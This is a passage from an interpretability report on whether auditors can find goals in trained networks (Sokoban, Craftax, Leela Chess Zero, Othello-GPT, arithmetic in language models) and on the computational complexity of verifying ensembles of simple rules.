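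Even so, examining this measure revealed a difference between what training rewarded and what the agent learned. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so a correct estimate of value would be lower for longer paths. The values in the path channels do not depend on length. The agent usually takes the shorter path anyway, because it connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but an auditor would want to know about it, and test scores alone would probably not reveal it.

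Nobody has given this agent a different goal. Bush and colleagues counted an attempted edit as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so the edits changed the agent's route but not its goal. Thomas Bush, who led that study, writes in a later blog post, *Searching for Goals*, that retargeting is infeasible in this environment. This is probably because every level of Sokoban sets the same task. An agent that has only ever pushed boxes onto targets has not needed an entry specifying what to do with boxes, and the game offers few other goals.

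### The Craftax agent

Bush therefore turned to Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters. The game rewards a long list of achievements, many of which help with later ones, so an agent might benefit from being able to switch between goals. He trained a network with about 5 million weights on a billion steps of the game and tried to retarget it, following Wentworth's proposal.

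Bush first trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were control probes that saw only the agent's observations. Adding the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals. He concludes that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals.

The probe result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. In Sokoban, a glance at the board doesn't show where a box will go, so a probe on the activations revealed something that wasn't obvious from the board. In Craftax, what an agent sees and carries usually makes it clear what it should do next, so the control probes would do well whether or not the network also stored its goal. The failed edits are more informative, though both tests would have missed a goal stored in a non-linear form.

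His other approach worked better. He trained the agent a little further on a changed reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. Then he took the weights that had changed the most and copied them into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01% to 1%, was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained one. This also worked with rewards for tasks such as crafting torches and building bridges across water.

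So changing a very small part of the network is enough to install a goal, but this doesn't show that the original goals sat in an equally small part. The penalty pushed the extra training toward small changes, so it is not surprising that a few weights accounted for most of the effect. The method also differs from retargeting as described in the previous section, because each new goal requires retraining a copy of the agent first.

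Bush thinks the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes". On this view, the copied weights strengthen heuristics the agent already had, such as those useful around cows, and there is no shared entry that specifies which goal to pursue. He found sets of weights tied to particular goals but sees no clear way to use them to give the agent an arbitrary goal. If he is right, the Craftax agent is closer to robot H than to robot S. Someone can use the method to change what the agent pursues, but an auditor can learn very little from it about what the agent currently pursues.

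### A thousand networks and one classifier

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a more general doubt. Given the raw weights of small networks, its classifiers could not identify which of two tasks each network had learned. Both tasks were easy enough that every network could learn its task, and non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones. The paper acknowledges that the choice of classifier might explain the failure, but argues that goals are not directly encoded. Different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, which philosophers call multiple realizability, so there may be no common pattern for a classifier to learn.

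The weights must still contain the answer, because a network's behavior depends only on its weights and its input. Anyone could find the answer by giving each network some points from both tasks and checking which points it sorts correctly. The failure shows that these classifiers could not extract the answer from a raw list of weights with the examples they had.

Goals are particularly hard to find in a raw list of weights. A hidden layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If each neuron's connections move with it, the network behaves identically in every order, but its list of weights changes. A classifier that sees only the lists has to learn that they describe the same network.

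Multiple realizability is also less of a problem for an auditor than for this classifier. The classifier had to apply one rule to many networks, while an auditor usually has one network and can study it for as long as necessary. A goal can sit in one place within each network even if that place differs between networks. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the path channels in their four other Sokoban networks by how well each channel predicted the agent's later moves. A method based on what a channel does can work even if the channel's position changes from one network to the next.

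The paper has a better argument, which does not depend on the experiment. A mouse might search for cheese by looking only for something yellow. Its goal would then depend partly on its surroundings, and nobody could find "cheese" in its brain because it isn't there. The maze agent's 11 channels might likewise respond to some visual feature of the cheese. As with robot S and the blue paint, the auditor would then need to know the environment as well as the network.

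The paper also cites research in which mice seemed to represent how far they had progressed through a task rather than a particular goal. Artificial agents might do something similar, in which case an auditor who looks only for a representation of the end state would find nothing, even in an agent that reliably reaches it.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, offers a test in a more capable system than the small maze and Sokoban networks. The engine normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search, but the network also plays well by itself. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied how the network solves puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They found that it represents the player's second move in that line, and that disturbing this information makes it less likely to choose the right first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead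 behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) identified more of the components involved. Because each puzzle has a single best line, these results show that the network looks ahead along that line, but not that it compares several plans.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the network plays the move its look-ahead finds. They applied the network's final step, which turns activations into a choice of move, to the activations of each earlier layer. In thousands of puzzles, including some checkmates in two moves, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not.

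The look-ahead was working in these puzzles. Probes could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Much of the information passed through a single connection between two squares, in one component of one layer. In 61.6% of cases, cutting that connection had a larger effect than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together.

A general preference for safe moves in the last layers overrode it. In their main set of these puzzles, 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network mostly played a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. On an ordinary mix of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. The training procedure would have put 93% of the weight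 on the correct move if run on these positions, so it was not the cause of the errors.

The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose. So an auditor could find the look-ahead, read the network's estimate of which move is better, and still predict the wrong move. The analysis of causes covers only one network, and puzzles favor risky moves more than ordinary games do. Even so, this is a clear example of heuristics overriding a search that an auditor might have assumed determined the move.

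### Putting a goal in a chosen place

If training doesn't reliably leave a goal in one place, developers may be able to make it do so. Ordinary networks tend to store more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated ones. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that hardware with fewer connections and more capable individual units would force networks to represent concepts separately. They reason mainly by analogy with simpler models such as decision trees, and have not built such a system. They cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues penalized connections between distant neurons and got more modular networks with a small loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

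Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tested a method that works on ordinary hardware. After each training example, the training procedure computes how every weight should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example, so that each kind of example trains only its assigned part of the network. For the activations a of some layer, it uses

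x = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where m is 1 for the parts that this example may train and 0 for the others, and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no correction pass back through it. The network's output is the same for any m, so the example still uses the whole network.

Researchers trained an agent on a grid with two kinds of squares to visit, diamonds and ghosts, and routed the two behaviors to separate modules. Removing the ghost module steered the agent toward the diamonds. This worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels, and it did better than methods that used the same labels to train the behavior directly. In a language model with 303 million weights, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single position in the activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also ended up there, although the researchers hadn't routed them. Adding one number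 at that position made the model write about California.

The spread to related words matters for auditing because developers will never label everything that belongs to a goal. But someone still has to think of the goal first, and the training data has to include cases that distinguish it from other goals. In the maze agent's training data, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so a developer who wanted to put "go to the cheese" in one module and "go to the corner" in another would have had almost no examples to tell them apart.

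An auditor would also have to check that the goal is nowhere else. Cloud and colleagues ran such a check on a network that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of its compressed code and 5 to 9 to the other, then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. The decoder reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. They could check this because they knew exactly which digits should be missing from that half.

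## Are the individual heuristics simple to understand?

If a network has no goal in one place, an auditor has to understand its rules instead. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* presents a fairly hopeful view of this task. Its "Heuristics Hypothesis" holds that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what neural networks compute. The paper also proposes, less confidently, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to produce very capable AI. The first claim matters more for auditing.

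The essay's examples are very simple. A network that recognizes animals might have the rule "if there are dog ears and a dog snout, add 5 to the evidence for a dog". A language model might have a lookup that returns Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower. An auditor can study such a rule without tracing everything else in the network, and so could come to understand the network one rule at a time. The auditor also wouldn't need to find a single correct list of rules, because the essay's criteria allow any list that reflects what the network computes, leaves nothing out, includes nothing unnecessary, and makes sense to people.

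The usefulness of such a list depends on how much it covers. The essay calls it a weak victory to explain a single run of the network, a medium victory to explain every run on some task, and a strong victory to know every heuristic in it. According to the essay, an explanation of one run may reveal nothing about what the network would do with a different input. An auditor therefore needs at least a medium victory.

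The essay also points out a weakness in its hypothesis. Almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if there is no limit on how many are used, so finding such a breakdown proves little. The testable claim is that people can understand the individual heuristics. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello and from arithmetic in language models.

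### One rule in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change color. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with eight layers and 25 million weights. It was trained on lists of moves from random legal games and learned to predict which moves are legal next. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. It was not trained to win, so it offers evidence about learned rules but not about goals.

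Linear probes can read from the network's activations whether each square is empty, "mine" or "theirs", where "mine" belongs to the player whose turn it is. When researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it seems to work out the board first and then the legal moves. In 2024, researchers studying how it does both said their best guess was a bag of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

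*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from that project, traces one of the rules in detail. It starts from a move early in one game, where the network's reading of square C4 went from undecided after layer 0 to "theirs" after layer 1. (Layer numbers start at 0.) The largest single contribution came from L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1. Its rule is:

If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

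A4 is on the top edge of the board, and the other three squares are directly below it. The turn passes after a player places a piece on A4, so "theirs" means the player who just moved. The rule is effectively a guess that the new piece captured the pieces below it.

L1N421 gets its information from layer 0. One neuron there fires when a player moves to A4, which pushes L1N421 to fire. Another, L0N377, pushes harder in the opposite direction if B4 is still empty. L0N377 depends on three attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier in the input. If B4 appears in the list of moves so far, these heads send a strong negative signal that stops L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire. The case study did not trace how an empty C4 blocks L1N421, but presumes the mechanism is similar. The rule can be stated in one line, but the network needs several neurons and attention heads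 to carry it out.

The rule is sometimes wrong, because a piece on A4 may capture along the top row or a diagonal without capturing along the column. In 37 of 50 sampled games, B4 and C4 were both "theirs" after the move to A4. In six others, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the remaining seven, it fired even though at least one of the squares was "mine". Later processing corrected the error in all seven games, but not until layer 3 in four of them and layer 4 in two. An auditor who had read only this rule would expect mistakes that the network as a whole does not make.

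The rule doesn't fully explain the reading of C4 either. By the case study's estimate, it accounts for 20% to 25% of the shift being explained. Two other neurons in the same layer, which also mark several squares below A4 as "theirs", contribute roughly another 30%. The rule also applies only to this column, so the network would need other neurons to make the same guess elsewhere on the board.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

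The 2024 team could cover much more of the network's other task, working out the legal moves from the board. They counted 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square, and checked whether single neurons detect them.

They scored the neurons by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a neuron's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of the cases where it should fire in which it does. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

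F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the job of L1N421 is to detect that B4 and C4 are both "theirs" after a move to A4. It fired in 44 of the 50 games and was right in 37, so its precision is 0.84. It fired every time it should have, so its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.91.

The team set a much higher threshold of 0.99. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons met it, each responding to a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

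This is high coverage for an auditor who wants a general picture of how the network works, but less reassuring for one looking for rare failures. Even a neuron with an F1 of 0.99 can be wrong about one time in a hundred, and no neuron in these layers detects the other quarter of the patterns that reliably. Yet the network's top choice is an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions, so it must handle the remaining patterns and the neurons' errors in some other way.

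The team ablated these neurons to check that the network uses them. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of a neuron's move by 1.5% on average and raised the probability of other moves by 0.03%, so each neuron slightly promotes its move. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress the move, even though they also respond to patterns that make it legal.

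The team suspects this comes from the training data. The games were random, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and the last layer may be lowering the probability of moves that earlier layers raised too far. Whatever the reason, an auditor who knew only when a layer 7 neuron fires would probably get its effect backward.

Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone. For example, a corner can't be a legal move in the first few turns but becomes more likely to be one later. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it doesn't check whether the move is legal on the current board. The team had the impression that such rules often cancel each other out, and that the network reaches the right answer because the correct rules outweigh the others.

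### Rules written by a program

Reading neurons by hand is slow, so Singh, Wen and colleagues automated this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which works through at most four yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. The questions concern who owns a square, which move came last and which pieces have just flipped. A program then turned the branches that predict strong firing into a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", often with several alternatives joined by "or".

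R² measures a tree's fit as the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the tree accounts for. In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. A tree with an R² just above 0.7 leaves almost 30% of the variation unexplained.

The unexplained part may not matter much in ordinary games. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity, it did much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6. They left layer 7 out of this experiment because simple rules don't explain it well.

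They also tested whether the trees pick out the right neurons for a particular rule. A move to H3, for instance, may be legal because of a line of pieces along a diagonal or because of one along a row. For each square, they ablated all the neurons whose trees respond to one such pattern. They then compared positions where that pattern was present with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the center of the board:

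| Effect of the ablation on the move | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% of positions |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% of positions |

The neurons identified using the trees do matter for the targeted pattern, since ablating them made the move's probability nearly vanish about ten times as often when that pattern was present as when the other one was. But in almost two-thirds of the positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability even after the researchers ablated every neuron they had found for the pattern. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves. The neurons must also do more than their rules describe, because ablating them had some effect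 on the other pattern too.

### A set of rules that failed

The strongest evidence against readable rules comes from a bachelor's thesis on how the network computes the board state, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025). Maar proposed a family of rules for flipping pieces. Each rule specifies a square already held by the player who just moved, a direction, and the number of opposing pieces (one to six) between that square and the new piece. For example, one neuron seemed to fire when a piece landed on one of three squares along a diagonal and captured the pieces between it and C2.

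Maar matched neurons to rules by comparing their average activity when a rule applied and when it didn't, over 10,000 games. To test the matches, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied to each move and set the others to their average activity. If the rules were right, the network should still have registered which pieces flipped. It did no better than with every neuron set to its average. The only exceptions were in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that many kept their original activity.

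Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. "Mild" seems right, because the experiment covered one family of rules, used a fairly loose matching criterion, and may have contained a bug. But Maar had good reasons to expect the neurons to follow the rules. Many had weights that fit, two randomly chosen examples looked as they should, and one of those also passed the ablation test. An auditor who checks a few rules by hand and finds them correct could easily assume, wrongly, that the rest are correct too.

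The thesis also describes a simple mechanism that isn't a heuristic in this report's sense. Attention heads seem to copy the color of each square from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves where the square flipped. This approximation matched the attention layers' output for 81.8% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% in some layers and parts of the board. The mechanism works like a running average over the game, so a search for neurons that respond to narrow conditions would miss it. Some of what the rules don't explain may therefore be easy to understand in other terms.

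### Simple rules in early layers, complex ones later

Neurons may also be the wrong unit to read, since each one tends to help represent several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) addresses this in a smaller, six-layer network that had learned Othello on a six-by-six board. For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder, a replacement for part of the layer that has many more units but uses only a few at a time. This makes each unit, or feature, more likely to represent a single concept. The network stayed almost as accurate with a transcoder in place, so the features capture nearly all the information its accuracy depends on.

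Zhang then fitted decision trees to the features. In layer 0, 58.1% of the features matched a tree with an F1 above 0.99. One of these features is active until somebody plays on either of two particular squares. The share of features that matched this closely fell to 16.7% in layer 1 and kept falling, to 1.8% in layer 5. With a threshold of 0.90, 70.8% of the features in layer 5 matched a tree, but Zhang says that most of those trees are too deep and complex for people to really understand.

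Singh and colleagues found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 of the larger network, which seems to suggest the opposite. The two results are hard to compare because the networks, units and criteria for simplicity all differ. Together they suggest that how much of a network counts as "simple rules" depends heavily on how one measures it.

Whether a heuristic looks simple also depends on the descriptions available to the auditor. Zhang's trees could use about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game, and a single tree worked well for over 70% of features. But for 13% to 20% of features, the list contained no adequate description, and more powerful classifiers did not help. These features might follow simple rules about something Zhang did not include.

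### Arithmetic in language models

Othello-GPT learned one narrow task, and it may be large enough to memorize far more rules than a typical network would have room for on a task of that size. Language models, by contrast, learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons in the arithmetic circuit by what they respond to. Some respond when a number or the answer lies in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder (such as when the first number is even), a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. Some neurons directly raise the probability of suitable answers, while others respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to pass information to later layers.

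Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if there was a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated it most and those the heuristic should cover. A neuron could therefore be labeled "first number is even" and still not activate on "226 − 68 =". This standard is much looser than the ones in the Othello studies.

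When the researchers removed all the neurons labeled with one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts where that heuristic applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other prompts, so the labels do describe something about what the neurons do. The model still got most answers right, partly because the heuristics don't always fire when they should and because several unrelated heuristics support each answer.

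The model's errors are harder to explain. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. A list of the rules that apply to a calculation would therefore not tell an auditor whether the model will get it right. The auditor would also need to know how strongly each neuron fires and how much it adds to each answer. Someone who can read every rule may still be unable to reason about their combined effect.

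Later work confirms parts of this account. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format affected accuracy a lot. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code but only 75.4% in symbols. Even so, the same small set of neurons was important in all three formats.

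The researchers then took problems that a model solved in code or in words but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. The copied activity came from a run that had already arrived at the right answer, so this shows that the formats share the neurons that deliver the answer, but not that those neurons follow the same rules in each format.

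The labels suggest that shared neurons only partly keep the same heuristics across formats. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 30.6% of these neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Most of the others had overlapping labels, and Naganna and colleagues emphasize this overlap. An auditor might reasonably emphasize the differences, since a label worked out from symbols may be incomplete or wrong for word problems.

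Other researchers describe the arithmetic differently. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions, which looks more like the method children learn at school. They also discuss a proposal by Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them somewhat like hours on a clock. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats the question as open. The accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be detecting part of a larger regular structure. If so, a list of rules for single neurons would be accurate but much longer than necessary.

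### How much an auditor would have to read

Most of the rules researchers have written down are simple enough for a patient reader to understand. It takes more work to find out when each rule is wrong, which other rules cancel it, and what causes the behavior that no known rule explains.

Even small tasks also involve many rules. Zhang looked for the fewest features each layer needs to keep the network about 99.5% accurate, and found a total of 2,605 across the layers for a six-by-six board. Only 290 of these match a rule almost perfectly. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter for that operation alone. With 3,200 neurons per operation, this implies between 7,500 and 9,300 different neurons for four operations on numbers up to 1,000.

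At one minute per rule, the Othello features would take about 43 hours to read and the arithmetic neurons 125 to 155 hours. A team could do either. But *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* guesses that a single run of a language model could involve up to a million heuristics. Reading a million would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and a run produces only one word or part of a word. One minute per rule is also optimistic, since the case study of L1N421 takes ten pages and attributes most of the shift it examined to other causes.

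An auditor may not have to read every rule separately. All 1,036 patterns in Othello follow from one sentence in the rules of the game, so a program can generate them and look for the matching neurons. Singh and colleagues released a tool that takes a pattern and returns the neurons that respond to it. One reason to expect many near-copies of the same rule is that a game can last 60 moves but the network has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time and has to check many squares in parallel. Even a tidy algorithm would look like a mass of local checks if a computer ran all the checks at once.

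This shortcut works only if the auditor knows the general rule and the network follows it everywhere. Training doesn't guarantee that a network treats every square alike, so each copy still has to be checked for exceptions, though a program can do much of the checking. For Othello and arithmetic, researchers knew the general rule and could compute the right answer to every test. For most of what language models do, such as giving advice or writing a summary, nobody knows a rule that would generate the list.

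## Does understanding every rule mean understanding the whole?

Suppose an auditor understands all 40 of robot H's rules and knows how many votes each one carries. The auditor still has to work out what the rules do together.

Suppose the square to the east is a stairwell, which the robot must never enter. One rule is a veto that subtracts five votes from east if that square is a stairwell. Three other rules each add two votes for east. The first fires if there is a shelf to the north, the second if there is a shelf to the south, and the third if the robot is in the western half of the floor. If no other rule fires, the robot enters the stairwell when the total for east is above zero. When any two of the three rules fire, the total is 4 − 5 = −1 and the robot stays out, but when all three fire, the total is 6 − 5 = 1 and the robot enters.

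None of the three rules is about stairs, and none is dangerous alone or in a pair. Removing any one of them would fix the fault, so an auditor who removed them one at a time could blame whichever they removed first. An auditor who checked all 780 pairs of H's rules would find nothing wrong. Checking all 9,880 groups of three would reveal this fault, but another might appear only when ten rules fire at once, and there are about 848 million groups of ten.

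### When rules share conditions

An auditor can find this fault much faster by adding up the positive votes. Each of the three rules depends on its own condition, and each condition can hold regardless of the others, so in the worst case every rule that favors east fires. Their votes total six, which is more than the veto's five. Raising the veto to seven votes would be enough to repair the robot.

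*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up the outputs of separate parts, each of which takes one input. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can quickly find the highest and lowest output of every part and add them up, even if the parts are neural networks. With neural networks as parts, this is no longer quick when the inputs can take a very large or continuous range of values, because finding the extremes of even one part is then hard.

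Even when every rule reads its own condition, it can be hard to tell whether a rule ever makes a difference. Suppose H has a fourth rule that adds one vote for east. Without it, the total for east can only be −5, −3, −1 or 1. Adding one vote never lifts any of these totals from zero or below to above zero, so the rule is redundant. The auditor has to know which totals the other rules can produce to discover this, and Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz proved that there is probably no quick way to check for redundancy that works for every additive model.

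If the second rule instead fires when the square to the north is open, it can't fire together with the first rule, which needs a shelf there. The worst case is then 4 − 5 = −1, so the robot is safe, even though the positive votes still add up to six. When rules share conditions, adding up the votes gives only an upper limit. If that limit is below zero, the auditor can stop; otherwise, they have to find out which rules can fire together.

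H's 40 conditions have 1.1 trillion possible combinations. A computer that tried a million per second would get through them in 13 days, but each further condition doubles the time. The auditor can skip many combinations. For example, a square can't be both open and shelved, which rules out a large share of them at once. But there may not always be enough shortcuts like this.

### How hard the general problem is

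Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. A problem is solvable in polynomial time, or PTIME, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If that power is two, a model twice as large takes four times as much work. Trying every combination of conditions is not polynomial, because each added condition doubles the work.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a short piece of evidence can prove that the answer is yes. "Is there a floor on which H enters the stairwell?" is in NP because anyone can check a proposed floor. "Does H stay out of the stairwell on every floor?" is in coNP, the class where a short piece of evidence can prove that the answer is no. The hardest questions in each class are called NP-complete and coNP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every question in both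 classes. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing kinds of models by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. Its example is a journal whose editors use a trained system to accept or reject papers. One explanation for a rejection is that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system would reject any such paper. This is a sufficient reason, a set of input features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. Another explanation is that the system would have accepted the paper if it had a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision is called the minimum change.

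Sufficient reasons and minimum changes both matter for an audit. Under the rule "If there is a stairwell to the east, H does not go east", a stairwell to the east is a sufficient reason for staying out. To check the rule, an auditor has to verify that H does not go east on any floor with a stairwell there. The minimum change is the number of squares that would have to be different before the robot drove into the stairwell.

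These questions are easy to answer for two simple kinds of model, decision trees and linear models. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches an answer, so a computer can check where every path consistent with the fixed features ends. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so a computer can set each free input to its worst value, as in the sum of positive votes.

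In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when several such models, called base models, vote as an ensemble. Their results cover both simple majorities and weighted votes. H takes a weighted vote of its rules, and each rule is a very small decision tree, so the results apply to H directly.

| Question | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either | One neural network |
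|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these features a sufficient reason? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Would changing at most k features be enough to alter the output? | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ is harder still. Computer scientists expect its hardest problems to remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step. Each of the three questions is in the same complexity class for an ensemble of simple models as for a neural network. The ensemble's difficulty comes from combining the models' votes.

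Even a single decision tree is hard to explain in the fewest possible terms. Accepting a reason that holds only with high probability doesn't always help. *Unifying Formal Explanations* describes a result that finding a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features takes polynomial time for a decision tree if the reason must always hold, but is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) if it only has to hold with a given probability.

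For tree ensembles and neural networks, the version with probabilities is harder again, according to the results collected in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026).

### Smaller rules or fewer rules

Making each rule smaller does not remove the difficulty. Bassan, Amir and colleagues proved that all of these questions stay hard even when every base model has a small fixed size. Checking a sufficient reason is already hard when each rule looks at up to three features.

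For example, suppose a robot's rules vote on its moves, and a vote from any one of three rules is enough to keep it out of the stairwell. Rule A fires if the square to the north is open. Rule B fires if the north is shelved and the south is open. Rule C fires if the south is shelved. Together, they keep the robot out whatever the layout. Without rule C, there would be a gap, because no rule would fire with shelves on both sides. A gap is easy to spot with three rules. With hundreds of rules about overlapping groups of three squares, finding one is among the best-known NP-complete problems, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete.

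A set of "if" rules like this is called a decision set, and people often choose such models because they are easy to read. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports a stark contrast between decision trees and these seemingly simpler models. It also reports that even models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain.

Having fewer rules does help if the rules are decision trees. A computer can pick one final answer from each tree and check whether a single input could lead to all of them. With k trees that have m final answers each, there are mᵏ combinations to check. A computer can handle the billion combinations from three trees with 1,000 answers each, but not the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ from 40 trees with four answers each. The 40 small trees are still much quicker to read, because they have only 160 answers in total, while the three large ones have 3,000.

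Bassan, Amir and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This counts against the view that many simple rules are easier to audit. Splitting a large rule into many small ones may make each one easier for a person to read but their combined behavior harder to verify.

### Two linear models and a sum

For linear models, even two are enough to make the problem hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Take the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target 22. Each number has a switch, and the total is the sum of the numbers whose switches are on:

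total = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ + 14x₄, where each x is 1 (on) or 0 (off).

The first model votes yes if 21.5 − total is at least zero, meaning the total is 21 or less. The second votes yes if total − 22.5 is at least zero, meaning the total is 23 or more. Under the paper's definition, one yes vote out of two is a majority, so the ensemble answers no only if the total is exactly 22.

With every switch off, the total is 0 and the answer is yes. Turning on the switches worth 3, 5 and 14 brings the total to the target of 22, and the answer becomes no. If the target is 20 instead, none of the 16 settings reaches it, so the answer is always yes. Deciding whether the ensemble ever answers no is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

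Anyone can understand this ensemble completely, in the ordinary sense, because it outputs "no" if the total is exactly 22. But someone who knows this rule and understands both models may still not know whether the ensemble ever outputs "no". Verifying a property of a mechanism can be hard even when understanding the mechanism is trivial.

The example is hard only if the numbers are large. With 40 numbers of up to 1,000, the total can't exceed 40,000, so a program can list the reachable totals, adding one number at a time, in about 1.6 million steps. If the numbers have 20 digits, the list could grow to a trillion entries. Networks usually store their weights with limited precision, so two linear models inside a network may be less of a problem than the theorem suggests. The result about many small rules doesn't depend on large numbers, because it holds even if every vote counts the same.

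### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These are all worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can check every ensemble, but a particular ensemble may still be easy to check, as H was when we could find the fault with a single sum. Researchers also translate tree ensembles into logic or optimization problems and run general-purpose solvers on them, which can often exploit any structure the problems have. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as one limitation of their approach.

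If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a general method that uses knowledge of every rule to check the whole quickly. They don't show that verifying a collection of rules is impossible, because a finite set of yes-or-no inputs can always be checked given enough time. Nobody designed a trained network to be hard to check, so it may be one of the easy cases, but the auditor has no guarantee that it is.

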